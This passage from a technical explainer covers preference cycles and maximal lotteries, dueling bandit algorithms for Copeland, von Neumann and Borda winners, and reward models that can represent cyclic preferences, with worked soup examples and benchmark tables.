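| **4** | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 | – | 0.75 | 3 | 0.55 | 0 |
| **5** | 0.975 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | 1 | 0.43 | 0 |

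Item 4 is the Copeland, Borda and random-walk winner, but the von Neumann winner, which is a lottery over the items, gives it zero probability. The lottery beats each of items 1, 2 and 3 with probability 0.5, item 4 with probability 0.517 and item 5 with probability 0.508.

An item that loses to the lottery, even narrowly, can't have any weight in a von Neumann winner. The lottery beats item 4 and at least breaks even against every other item, so it would beat any other lottery that gave item 4 some weight, and a lottery that another lottery beats isn't a von Neumann winner.

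Somebody who has to choose one item permanently might still reasonably pick item 4, which has the best average. The lottery draws item 1 a third of the time, even though item 1 loses to item 5 almost every time. The lottery's guarantee is useful to someone who can draw repeatedly, or who faces an opponent that will exploit a fixed choice.

### How often do the definitions agree?

Zoghi and colleagues compared four of the definitions on random subsets of the 136 search rankers whose preferences came from simulated clicks. The table shows how often each pair of definitions shared at least one winner. Every item with a positive weight in the von Neumann winner counts as a winner.

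| | von Neumann | Borda | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copeland** | 99.94% | 51.49% | 56.15% |
| **von Neumann** | | 77.66% | 82.11% |
| **Borda** | | | 94.81% |

Copeland and von Neumann winners always include a Condorcet winner when one exists, whereas Borda and random-walk winners depend heavily on the size of each win. The near-perfect agreement between Copeland and von Neumann winners also makes sense when a few rankers form a cycle above the rest, because those rankers tend to have the most wins and all the probability in the von Neumann winner's distribution.

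The choice between averages and majorities therefore matters much more in these data than the choice between Copeland and von Neumann winners. Even when the methods pick different winners, the choice may matter little, because some of the top rankers are almost evenly matched.

The lotteries also used few rankers. Dudík and colleagues examined more than a million sets of these rankers and never found a von Neumann winner that used more than five. The vast majority used one or three, and fewer than 0.03% used five. The number is odd unless some margins cancel exactly. With two items, for example, the one that beats the other gets all the weight. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, also cite simulated elections with up to 30 options in which the average lottery used fewer than four, under several assumptions about voters.

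### The case for maximal lotteries

Germain Kreweras described maximal lotteries in 1965, Peter Fishburn studied them in more detail in 1984, and economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have since reinvented them several times. The main theoretical argument for them comes from Brandl and colleagues, who start with two requirements:

- **Population-consistency:** If two groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group should be able to choose it too.
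- **Composition-consistency:** Adding variants of one item should not affect the probabilities of other items. The variants should divide their share as they would if they were the only items available.

Items count as variants if no voter ranks any other item between them. Unlike exact clones, variants can differ in popularity.

Maximal lotteries satisfy population-consistency because the margins in the combined group are a weighted average of the margins in the two smaller groups. A lottery that at least breaks even against every item in both groups therefore also does so in the combined group. Brandl and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, no other rule satisfies both requirements. Fishburn had also allowed versions that transform the margins first. For example, a version that counts only which item wins each pair would give each of the three soups a probability of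 one third. Under the theorem's conditions, only the version that uses the margins unchanged satisfies both requirements.

Every rule that doesn't use lotteries lacks at least one desirable property. Borda's rule is population-consistent but vulnerable to clones. *Ranked pairs*, a method for breaking cycles, isn't vulnerable to clones and always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one, but it violates population-consistency. So does every other non-random rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026), population-consistency and electing Condorcet winners already conflict with three options and no more than nine voters.

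Brandl and Brandt also extend the original theorem, which deals with fractions of a population, to elections with a finite number of voters. They note that the theorem assumes an unlimited supply of possible items. With a fixed supply of five or more, other rules can also satisfy both requirements, though the lotteries they choose are still approximately maximal.

*Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) shows that with maximal lotteries, voters never get a worse result by voting than by staying at home, if they judge two lotteries by which is more likely to produce the option they prefer. No non-random rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one can guarantee this. Someone who mainly wants to avoid one terrible option might judge lotteries differently, and could still be better off staying at home.

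Maximal lotteries also have a guarantee about average satisfaction. Suppose voters and options are points in space, and voters prefer closer options. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) describes a proof that the expected average distance from voters to the option a maximal lottery chooses is at most three times the smallest possible average. A Condorcet winner has the same guarantee. Earlier rules with a better guarantee all mix maximal lotteries, or an approximation of them, with another rule.

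### What are the objections?

Many people dislike leaving a decision to chance. If the draw selects soup A, 80% of customers would rather have had C, and it is little comfort to them that the lottery breaks even on average. Brandl and colleagues accept that using lotteries for a US presidential election would be highly controversial, but reply that a maximal lottery involves chance only when there is no Condorcet winner, which is rare in political elections. Luck also evens out when a group chooses often, as coworkers do when choosing where to have lunch. The weights can also be shares instead of probabilities, so the cook could serve B on half of all days, A on a third and C on a sixth.

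Lotteries don't remove the incentive to misreport preferences, either. No voter can gain by misreporting when there is a Condorcet winner, but *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) notes that some voter usually can when every option loses to at least one other.

Adding an option can help one that was losing. In an example from *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026), two of three voters prefer option 1 to option 2, so option 2 is chosen with probability 0. Adding a third option that beats option 1 but loses to option 2 creates a symmetric cycle, and option 2's probability rises to 1/3 because it beats the new option.

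#### Small changes in votes

The weights in a maximal lottery can jump when a majority changes sides. In Oakland's school board election, the lottery would have given Hutchinson about 66% of the weight, Manigo 28% and Resnick 6%. If 25 votes had switched from Manigo to Hutchinson, Hutchinson would have received 100%.

A change in who votes can have the same effect. Khalaf and colleagues imagine three models and two groups of users, with every margin equal to 0.6. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, so their preferences form a cycle. When English speakers make up 49% of users, models 1 and 3 get 49.5% each and model 2 gets 1%, but when they make up 51%, model 1 gets 100%.

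However, the old lottery is still almost as good after such a jump. The lottery computed for 49% English speakers would win at least 49.4% of the time against every model if the share rose to 51%. In general, if no margin changes by more than 0.02, the lottery's expected margin against any item can't fall by more than 0.02. Instability is therefore a minor problem for someone who uses the lottery to choose items, but a bigger one for a leaderboard that publishes the weights, because readers would see a model lose half the total weight after a tiny change in the audience.

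#### Minorities

If 51% of people prefer A to B, a maximal lottery between the two always chooses A, even if the other 49% prefer B. Khalaf and colleagues found a less extreme case in votes from LMArena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. Across all users, the lottery put its entire weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, although that model did noticeably worse with users who wrote in some languages. Choosing a Condorcet winner has the same problem, since a maximal lottery puts all its weight on one item only when that item at least ties with every other.

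*Random dictatorship* picks one voter at random and adopts that person's first choice, so the minority would get its way 49% of the time. But the result depends on chance in almost every election, and any option that even one voter ranks first has some chance of winning, however much everyone else dislikes it. The method also requires people's first choices, which comparisons of a few pairs don't reveal.

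Khalaf and colleagues propose *robust lotteries* instead. A robust lottery maximizes its lowest expected margin across groups of users, or across the mixes of groups that the developer considers plausible. On the LMArena data, the robust lottery divided its weight among four models. On votes set aside for testing, robust lotteries raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. However, they are not population-consistent, and somebody has to decide which groups to include.

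#### A separate lottery for each task

Another response is to stop averaging over people and tasks that the system can tell apart. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) proposed maximal lotteries for comparing AI agents overall. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) adapts them to particular prompts, tasks or groups of users. Its method, NashEval, learns to predict a lottery for each context and treats all the agents with positive weight as joint winners. The main difficulty is that people have compared only a few agents in any one context, so NashEval estimates the missing margins and corrects for how the observed comparisons were selected.

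NashEval also deals with sudden jumps by adding a penalty that makes the lottery unique and limits how far the weights can move when the margins change slightly. Developers can include the cost of running each agent in the penalty. The resulting lottery may lose slightly to some agent, and a larger penalty makes the weights steadier but allows a bigger loss.

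## How do online comparison algorithms work without a Condorcet winner?

If there is no Condorcet winner, an algorithm designed to find one may never settle on an item and can keep choosing weak ones indefinitely. Algorithms that look for a different kind of winner avoid this problem. With enough comparisons, a Copeland winner is only slightly harder to learn than a Condorcet winner, but a Borda winner is much harder.

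In a canteen version of the dueling bandit problem, the cook gives every customer two small bowls of soup and notes which one they prefer. Every bowl of a soup worse than the best one adds to the regret. Once the cook is confident which soup is best, both bowls can contain it. The cook learns nothing from that comparison, but it adds no regret if that soup really is the best.

### What counts as a loss?

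If there is a Condorcet winner w, the usual regret for comparing items i and j is the average of w's leads over them:

½ · [(p(w,i) − ½) + (p(w,j) − ½)].

Here an item's *lead* is the amount by which its comparison probability exceeds 1/2. The regret is zero only if both items are w. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (Wang and Ding, 2026) uses simpler versions, in which each comparison adds either 0 or 1 to the regret. *Strong regret* is 0 only if both items are the winner, while *weak regret* is 0 if at least one of them is. Weak regret suits a canteen where customers can eat the bowl they prefer.

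Without a Condorcet winner, none of these formulas means anything, and the learner needs another standard:

- **Copeland regret** is 2c* − c(i) − c(j), where c(i) is the share of other items that i beats and c* is the highest such share.
- **Borda regret** is b* − ½ · [b(i) + b(j)], where b(i) is the Borda score of i and b* is the highest Borda score.
- **von Neumann regret** is the average margin that the best single opponent would have had over the two chosen items, added up over all comparisons. If the learner compares i_t with j_t at time t, it is the largest value, over all items k, of ½ · Σ_t [m(k,i_t) + m(k,j_t)].

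The choice matters even with three soups. Suppose again that A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 80 to 20. The average regret per comparison is:

| What the cook serves | Copeland | Borda | von Neumann |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only A** | 0 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| **Only B** | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Only C** | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **A, B and C at random, with weights 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6** | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

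A cook who serves only A has no Copeland regret, even though 80% of customers prefer C to A. A low regret therefore means little unless we know which kind of regret was measured.

### Why does RUCB never settle?

RUCB, the algorithm that Zoghi and colleagues proposed in 2013, gives every item the benefit of the doubt. For each pair, it computes an upper estimate of the probability that i beats j:

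i's share of wins so far + √(α · ln t / n).

Here n is the number of times this pair has been compared, t is the total number of comparisons, and α is a constant above 1/2 that controls how much the algorithm explores. Suppose α = 0.51, t = 1,000 and i has won 40 of 100 comparisons with j. The upper estimate is 0.59, so i could still be the better item. If i had won 160 of 400, the estimate would be 0.494, and RUCB would treat i as beaten by j.

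Each comparison then takes three steps:

1. RUCB lists the possible champions, which are the items whose upper estimate is at least 1/2 against every other item, and picks one at random. If the list is empty, it picks any item at random.
2. It chooses the opponent with the highest upper estimate against the champion. The champion also counts as a possible opponent for itself, with a value of exactly 1/2.
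3. It compares the two and records the result.

If there is a Condorcet winner, RUCB's upper estimate of each rival's chance of beating it eventually falls below 1/2. The winner is then its own strongest opponent, so RUCB compares it with itself, which adds no regret. Only occasional checks of other options still add regret. These become rarer over time, and the total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

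In a cycle, some rival beats the champion, and the upper estimate of that rival's probability of winning stays above 1/2, so RUCB does not compare the champion with itself. With enough data, the list of possible champions becomes empty, and from then on RUCB picks its champion at random from all the items, including the worst.

Zoghi and colleagues tested this in 2015 on their five search rankers without a Condorcet winner. RUCB's regret grew linearly, so quickly that the full curve didn't fit on their graph. Three of the rankers form a nearly even cycle above the other two, and the harm comes from choosing the weaker two rather than from the cycle. A random champion is one of the weaker two 40% of the time, which alone adds at least 0.25 to the Copeland regret per comparison, on average, for as long as the algorithm runs.

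### Two algorithms that find Copeland winners

*Copeland Dueling Bandits*, the 2015 paper that reports this experiment, also introduces two algorithms that don't need a Condorcet winner. Both assume that no item beats another with probability exactly 1/2.

**Copeland Confidence Bound** (CCB) keeps upper and lower estimates for each pair. It optimistically uses the upper estimates to count how many opponents each item might beat, and picks a champion from the items with the highest count. It then pessimistically picks the opponent most likely to show that the champion is not a Copeland winner, meaning an item that beats the most others.

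CCB differs from RUCB mainly in which opponents it allows. It excludes any item already known to beat the champion, since another loss to that item would reveal nothing new, and focuses on comparisons whose results are still in doubt. Once no such comparisons remain, it compares the champion with itself, even if the champion loses to some other items.

CCB also saves comparisons by keeping two kinds of shortlist. The first contains the items that could still be Copeland winners. CCB removes an item from it when the most opponents that item might beat is fewer than the number another item certainly beats. The second kind lists, for each item, rivals that have clearly beaten it. If a Copeland winner loses to L items, any item that loses to L + 1 others can't be a Copeland winner, so CCB needs to store only L + 1 strong rivals to rule an item out. In the five-ranker problem, that means two.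 When CCB stops comparing a pair, the range around its estimate slowly widens, so CCB has to recheck old results from time to time. Rechecking a few strong rivals takes far fewer comparisons than rechecking every opponent.

With K items, C Copeland winners and T comparisons, CCB's expected regret is at most proportional to

[K² + (C + L) · K · ln T] / Δ²,

where Δ is the smallest lead that matters for identifying the winners. Earlier algorithms for Copeland winners had regret of order K² · log T, because they compared every pair over and over. In random sets of the 136 search rankers, C and L were usually much smaller than K.

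**Scalable Copeland Bandits** (SCB) turns the problem into an ordinary bandit problem, in which the learner picks one item at a time and receives a numerical reward. To get a reward for soup A, SCB picks another soup at random and compares the two until the winner is clear. The reward is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, so A's average reward is the share of other soups it beats. A standard algorithm can then eliminate soups with low averages.

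SCB works in blocks of 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, squaring the length each time. In each block it looks for a Copeland winner, then compares the one it finds with itself until the block ends. Its expected regret is at most proportional to

K · (L + log K) · log T / Δ_min²,

where Δ_min is the smallest lead in any pair.

SCB avoids CCB's K² term, which can dominate when there are many items. Ignoring constants, K · ln T reaches K² when ln T = K. This takes about 150 comparisons with 5 items and about 10⁸⁷ with 200, the number of experiments that the search engine Bing reportedly ran at once.

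SCB's weakness is that it must determine the winner of each match it starts, even between two nearly identical low-ranked items. CCB can often leave such matches undecided. For the full set of 136 rankers, replacing Δ with Δ_min would make CCB's bound about 1,400 times as large.

The experiments are consistent with this. CCB had the lowest regret on the five rankers, while SCB did far better than CCB on an artificial problem with 500 items. CCB even had slightly lower regret than RUCB on a problem with a Condorcet winner, where SCB did much worse than both.

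In *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem*, Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa (2016) derived the lowest long-run regret that any consistently good algorithm can achieve. For sets of 16 search rankers, CCB's bound was about 1,300 times higher than this minimum. They also give an algorithm that reaches the minimum, but it may take too long to compute, so they recommend a faster version whose bound is only about 9% higher. In a test on search rankers, the faster version had less than a third of its competitors' regret.

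### How do two learners find a von Neumann winner?

*Sparring* has two learning algorithms play the two cooks' game from the proof that a von Neumann winner always exists. In each round, both algorithms pick a soup and a customer chooses between the two. The algorithm that picked the winning soup gets a reward of 1, and the other gets −1. Each algorithm needs only its own past choices and rewards, so it can be an ordinary bandit algorithm.

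Since the other player is learning too, the rewards keep changing. A soup that wins now may lose later because the opponent has learned to choose one that beats it. The players therefore need algorithms whose guarantees hold for any sequence of rewards. With K soups and T rounds, such an algorithm's total reward falls short of what the best single soup would have earned against the same opposing soups by at most order √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors.

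Sparring works because the two guarantees add up neatly. If i_t and j_t are the players' choices in round t, then

max_k Σ m(k,j_t) − Σ m(i_t,j_t) ≤ R, and

max_k Σ m(k,i_t) − Σ m(j_t,i_t) ≤ R.

The game is zero-sum, so the second terms cancel when the two lines are added. The two maxima then sum to at most 2R. The von Neumann regret is at most half this sum, so it is at most R.

Dividing by T shows that no soup can beat either player's choices by an average margin of more than 2R/T. This limit shrinks as T grows, so each player's average choices approach a von Neumann winner. Halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons. The guarantee applies only to the average over the whole history, so the latest choices may still cycle.

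Nir Ailon, Zohar Karnin and Thorsten Joachims suggested sparring in 2014, and Dudík and colleagues extended it to policies that choose an item according to the context. The bound then also grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies, so going from a thousand policies to a million raises it by at most 41%. But sparring needs time and memory for each policy, which may make it impractical with millions of policies. Dudík and colleagues also offer two algorithms that avoid listing the policies, but their regret grows with T^(2/3).

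Sparring may also have lower regret than √(KT) suggests. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) cites a bound of order √(sT), where s is the number of items with positive weight in the von Neumann winner. The bound requires a unique von Neumann winner and omits terms that depend on the particular problem. In the search data, s was usually one or three. With 136 rankers and s = 3, √(sT) is about a seventh of √(KT).

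### Why is a Borda winner expensive to learn?

Finding a Borda winner can be treated as an ordinary bandit problem. To test soup A, a cook compares it with another soup chosen at random. A's Borda score is its average share of wins in such comparisons. In 2013 Zoghi and colleagues concluded from this that finding a Borda winner needed no special methods.

Random opponents work if the cook only wants to find the winner. But if regret counts both bowls, they add a lot of regret, because many of them are bad soups. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) shows that no algorithm can avoid this extra regret in general. The soup with the highest Borda score may rank first only because of its results against bad soups, so a learner has to keep serving soups it already knows are bad.

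In the earlier example, A beats B and C with probability 0.51 each, and B beats C with probability 0.99, so the Borda winner is B. The cook can discover this only by serving C, whose Borda score is 0.25 compared with B's 0.74. Each comparison of B with C adds about 0.25 to the Borda regret, even if the cook is already sure that C is the worst.

Suppose the cook first compares n random pairs and then always serves the soup that looks best. The first stage adds regret proportional to n. It leaves errors of about 1/√n in the scores, which could add as much as T/√n regret over the remaining time. These two amounts balance when n is about T^(2/3), so by this rough calculation the total regret also grows as T^(2/3).

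Saha and colleagues prove that when preferences can change over time, the best possible regret for K options over T rounds is of order K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. Their algorithm, Dueling-EXP3, achieves this by choosing options with high estimated scores more often while always exploring some at random. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) proves that regret must sometimes grow as T^(2/3) even when the preference probabilities never change.

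The problem is hardest when scores are very close. If the best item's Borda score is at least Δ above the others, Saha and colleagues give an algorithm with regret of order K · log(KT) / Δ². An ordinary bandit algorithm's regret bound would have Δ in place of Δ², so with a gap of 0.01, the Borda bound is about 100 times as large.

### What does each target cost?

The table omits constants and, in the last three rows, logarithmic factors. The first three rows are for fixed lead sizes, and the two Copeland rows also assume few Copeland winners, each with few losses.

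| Method | Target | Assumption | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best Condorcet methods** | Condorcet winner | a Condorcet winner exists | K · log T |
| **CCB** | Copeland winner | no exact ties | K² + K · log T |
| **SCB** | Copeland winner | no exact ties | K · log K · log T |
| **Sparring** | von Neumann winner | none | √(KT) |
| **Dueling-EXP3** | Borda winner | none | K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) |
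| **Borda with a fixed gap** | Borda winner | the best score leads by at least Δ | K / Δ² |

After a million comparisons, ln T is about 14, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. These numbers can't be used to rank the algorithms, because the regret in each row is defined differently. The logarithmic rates also omit a constant that depends on the leads. If two top items are almost even, that constant can be so large that √(KT) is the better guarantee for any realistic T.

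A developer doesn't always have to decide beforehand whether a Condorcet winner exists. Versatile-DB (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) is a form of sparring that uses better learners. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) reports that Versatile-DB's regret grows with log T if preferences are stable and there is a Condorcet winner, and with √(KT) if preferences change but the winner stays the same. The argument for sparring doesn't need a Condorcet winner, so the same algorithm should also keep von Neumann regret to about √(KT) when there isn't one.

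Akash and colleagues extend these guarantees to comparisons of more than two items in which the learner sees only the winner. Their method fills all the places with copies of two items, so some comparisons are wasted on identical copies. This waste at most doubles the Condorcet regret in both stable and changing conditions, though a further factor of up to two applies in the stable case.

### Has dropping the assumption become cheaper?

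The big improvement for Copeland winners came in 2015, when long-run regret fell from K² · log T to about K · log T, where K is the number of options and T the number of comparisons. The main advances of 2026 are instead in finding a Condorcet winner more efficiently when one is known to exist.

The obvious way to identify a Condorcet winner w with an error probability of at most δ is to confirm that it beats every other item. This takes a number of comparisons of order

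log(1/δ) · Σ 1 / (p(w,i) − ½)².

But an example from Komiyama and colleagues shows that there can be a shortcut. Item 1 beats items 2, 3 and 4 with probability 0.6 each. Among the others, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 2, each with probability 0.9. Items 2, 3 and 4 each lose to another item in this cycle, so if a Condorcet winner exists, it must be item 1, even if item 1 has never been compared with anything. The win probabilities in the cycle exceed 0.5 by 0.4, while item 1's exceed it by only 0.1, so each win in the cycle takes about a sixteenth as many comparisons to confirm.

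Saad and colleagues work out how many comparisons such shortcuts can save. To rule out an item, the learner must find an opponent that beats it and then confirm the result. If s of the K items beat it with a lead of at least Δ, finding one takes roughly K / (s · Δ²) comparisons, and confirming the result takes about log(1/δ) / Δ². A win by a stronger opponent takes fewer comparisons to confirm, but such an opponent may be harder to find. Their algorithm balances the comparisons used for finding and confirming without knowing the leads in advance. In each round, it scores the remaining items by their results against strong and typical opponents, then drops the lowest-scoring eighth. With many items, it can need up to K times fewer comparisons than an earlier method, and matching lower bounds show that little further improvement is possible.

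Wang and Ding use a knockout tournament instead. They start with one item and add groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each group holds its own knockout, and its winner plays the current champion. A Condorcet winner wins all its matches if the tests are accurate, so it doesn't matter whether the other items form cycles. For fixed leads, the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to K, without assuming transitivity.

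The tournament can still waste comparisons on two weak items that are nearly even. In one simulation, halving the smallest lead between any two items multiplied the number of comparisons by about 4.6, even though the Condorcet winner's leads stayed the same. A developer who knows a lower bound on the winner's leads can avoid this by limiting the length of each match.

Both methods depend on the assumption that a Condorcet winner exists. When every item loses to another, ruling out all but one doesn't show that the last one is any good. A knockout would still produce a winner, but as with the cook's three soups, the result would depend on the order of the matches. By contrast, an algorithm that looks for Copeland winners has to check the leading item's own results. When there is a Condorcet winner, Saad and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for identifying it than the 2015 guarantee for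 identifying it as a Copeland winner, so the advantage of assuming that one exists has grown for this task.

The gap in regret is widest for Borda winners. Suppose the best of ten items leads each of the others by 0.1, in head-to-head comparisons for a Condorcet winner or in Borda score for a Borda winner. Akash and colleagues' formulas then give a long-run regret of about 90 · log T for the Condorcet winner and 9,000 · log T for the Borda winner, leaving out constants. A better algorithm might narrow the difference, but their lower bound for Borda regret is still about 900 · log T.

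## Can a preference model represent cycles, and is it worth the cost?

Several kinds of preference model can represent cycles, using as few as two numbers per answer instead of one. There is little evidence that representing cycles helps with language models. The largest reported gain comes from a test on which a model that gives each answer a single score could achieve perfect accuracy. If cycles among answers are as rare as in most measurements of judge models, representing them could raise accuracy by only about one percentage point.

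### Reading both answers together

The simplest option is a model that takes a prompt and two answers and returns the probability that the first answer is better. Judge models already work this way. Such a model can represent any cycle because it scores each pair separately.

A reward model needs 64 evaluations to score 64 answers, but a pairwise preference model needs 2,016 to compare every pair. Its verdict may also depend on which answer comes first. Averaging over both orders fixes that but doubles the number of evaluations to 4,032. A knockout tournament needs only 63 comparisons, but if there is a cycle among the top answers, the winner depends on how the answers are paired.

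The extra computation is negligible for a developer who only needs to compare two answers, but it matters when a system has to pick from many candidates or judge large batches of answers during training.

### Two numbers per answer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model (GPM) that reads each answer only once. It turns the answer into a list of numbers, or vector. In the smallest version, answer i becomes a point (x_i, y_i), and its score against answer j is

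s(i,j) = x_i · y_j − y_i · x_j.

Swapping i and j reverses the sign of the score, a property called *skew symmetry*. The logistic function turns the score into a probability, so p(i,j) and p(j,i) add up to one and the order of presentation can't matter.

If the points lie on a circle of radius 1, the score is the sine of the angle from i to j. With A at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240, the score for A over B is the sine of 120 degrees, about 0.87, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.70. The same angle separates B from C and C from A, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.70. Multiplying all the scores by a constant makes the cycle stronger or weaker, and GPM learns a multiplier that depends on the prompt.

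The same formula also covers ordinary scores, because if y is 1 for every answer, s(i,j) is x_i − x_j, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Points close together on the circle also behave almost as if they had scores, because the sine of a small angle is nearly proportional to the angle. This approximation fails for points further apart. For example, with A at 0 degrees, B at 80 and C at 160, A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.73, but A beats C with probability only 0.58, so these preferences are weakly but not moderately transitive.

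Two numbers per answer can represent the preferences among any three answers, cyclic or not, if the points needn't lie on a circle. Larger sets may need more. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough vectors can represent any table of probabilities, but 100 answers can take 100 numbers each. That is 10,000 numbers in total, more than the 4,950 needed to store one probability for each pair. Real preferences may need far fewer, and their experiments use vectors of two to eight numbers.

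### A winner above a cycle

Two numbers can't represent the cook's fourth soup, D, which beats A, B and C while those three form a cycle. A point on the circle beats any point less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to any point less than half a turn behind. Three points that form a cycle surround the centre, so wherever D is placed, at least one of them is less than half a turn behind it and beats it. Huang and colleagues prove that longer vectors can represent some of these cases, but that for any fixed length there is a cycle where no vector of that length beats every member.

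They therefore add an ordinary score to each answer:

log-odds(i over j) = (r_i − r_j) + s(i,j).

HodgeRank splits comparison data in much the same way, but Huang and colleagues' hybrid model learns both parts from the text, so it also works for new answers. In the earlier HodgeRank example, the best scores left log-odds of 1 unexplained for each pair. The hybrid model can represent these log-odds exactly by placing the three answers at evenly spaced points on a circle and using a suitable multiplier. To represent another answer that beats all three, the model only has to give it a high enough score.

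Huang and colleagues tested this on artificial preferences among four answers, three in a cycle and one that beats them all. A plain ranking can get at most five of the six pairs right. The hybrid model learned faster than a GPM with four numbers per answer and ended up more accurate. A GPM with two numbers per answer failed to learn the cycle.

### Do the gains come from cycles?

Both groups also tested their models on ordinary benchmarks, using two small language models as a starting point: Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. RewardBench checks whether a model prefers the better of two answers. In most of RewardBench 2, the model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the best vector length for each method:

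| Benchmark and starting model | Bradley–Terry | GPM | Hybrid | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RewardBench, Gemma** | 74.85 | 82.29 | – | Zhang and colleagues |
| **RewardBench, Llama** | 90.56 | 91.90 | – | Zhang and colleagues |
| **RewardBench 2, Gemma** | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 | Huang and colleagues |
| **RewardBench 2, Llama** | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 | Huang and colleagues |

GPM's gain of 7.4 points on RewardBench is large, but it can't come from representing cycles. Each prompt has only two answers, so a model that gives each answer a single score could get every prompt right by scoring the better answer higher. Something else about GPM must have made it learn better from the same 80,000 or so comparisons.

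It isn't clear what gives GPM its advantage. The multiplier and the rule that every vector has length 1 aren't essential, since a GPM with two outputs and neither of these features still reached 80.98 with Gemma. Perhaps the extra outputs make training easier, or the Bradley–Terry baseline was badly tuned. A fairer baseline would have as many outputs as GPM but combine them into one score. On RewardBench 2, where Huang and colleagues trained all the models themselves, GPM's advantage almost disappeared.

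Even on prompts with more answers, modeling cycles may not improve accuracy much. A ranking has to get at least one pair wrong in each cyclic triple. For judge models, usually at most 4% of triples are cyclic. At that rate, with three answers to each prompt, a perfect model of the cycles would beat the best ranking by only 1.3 percentage points in pairwise accuracy. The rate for human preferences is unknown and could be higher.

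Zhang and colleagues test GPM on four sets of cyclic preferences, each with only 216 to 363 examples. GPM gets 100% of comparisons right, while Bradley–Terry gets between 50% and 63%. They describe the Bradley–Terry result as random guessing, although a ranking can get two of the three pairs in a cycle right, or 67%. They built the cycles themselves from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, by changing the criterion from pair to pair. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. The result confirms that GPM can learn a cycle, which the mathematics already guaranteed, but not that people's preferences contain cycles.

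The hybrid model's gains of 1.23 and 0.85 points could be due to chance. Each category of RewardBench 2 has roughly 100 to 500 prompts, so one model's average has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Comparing two models on the same prompts removes some of this noise, but probably not enough to rule out chance. Huang and colleagues emphasize the category for questions with several correct answers, where the hybrid beats the best alternative by about one percentage point with each starting model, but that is a difference of one prompt in a category of about 100.

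Their own ablations, which remove one component at a time, support the same conclusion. With Llama and a longer vector, dropping the rule that vectors have length 1 raised the average from 70.67 to 71.25, which is higher than the full model's best result. The model also doesn't fully separate scores from cycles. If the cyclic part contained only cycles, its vectors should average to zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part was therefore doing some ordinary ranking.

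### Better predictions in StarCraft but not in tennis

Games are a better place to look for real cycles, because one style of play can be strong against some opponents and weak against others. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) uses a model related to GPM. It limits the total size of all the dimensions together (the *nuclear norm* of the table of log-odds) instead of fixing their number in advance, which allows a few strong patterns and many weak ones. This makes the fitting problem convex, so an algorithm can find the best solution without getting stuck at a worse one.

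| Data | Players | Pairs that had met | Accuracy, Bradley–Terry | Accuracy, Lee and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **StarCraft II** | 1,958 | 1.9% | 71.3% | 76.6% |
| **Men's tennis** | 723 | 6.4% | 65.8% | 65.2% |

Both accuracies are for held-out matches. The StarCraft result is the best evidence here that a model that doesn't assume transitivity can be worth using. In this strategy game, players choose between combat units that are strong against some units and weak against others, so cycles are plausible. In tennis, the extra flexibility slightly reduced accuracy.

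Still, better prediction doesn't prove that there are cycles, because changes in form could explain part of the poor fit of single scores, as in the tests on team sports. Both models give each player fixed abilities for the whole period. A Bradley–Terry model with scores that change over time would be a useful extra baseline.

Lee and Chen also report that, in their fitted model, 70% of StarCraft triples violate strong stochastic transitivity, counting violations of any size. If the three log-odds in each triple were independent random numbers, 75% of triples would violate it but only 25% would be cycles. The 70% therefore isn't an estimate of how common cycles are, especially since the model's probabilities for 98% of the pairs are guesses.

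### How much can a model do without cycles?

A model can be much more flexible than Bradley–Terry without allowing cycles. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) studies how accurately one can estimate all the comparison probabilities assuming only strong transitivity.

This matters in their example of four cars, which have fuel economies of 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre. The more economical cars are also more comfortable. Buyers always choose the more economical car if the difference is at least 10, and otherwise usually choose the more comfortable one. As in the earlier example with four items, the resulting probabilities can satisfy strong transitivity even though no scores fit them for any function f. The rule is close to the one Tversky described, but it produces no cycle here because both attributes rank the cars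 in the same order.

Their main result is that, in the worst case, strong transitivity costs almost nothing in accuracy compared with a Bradley–Terry model that is actually correct. The table shows how quickly the average squared error in the probabilities falls, where n is the number of items and q is the share of pairs that somebody has compared:

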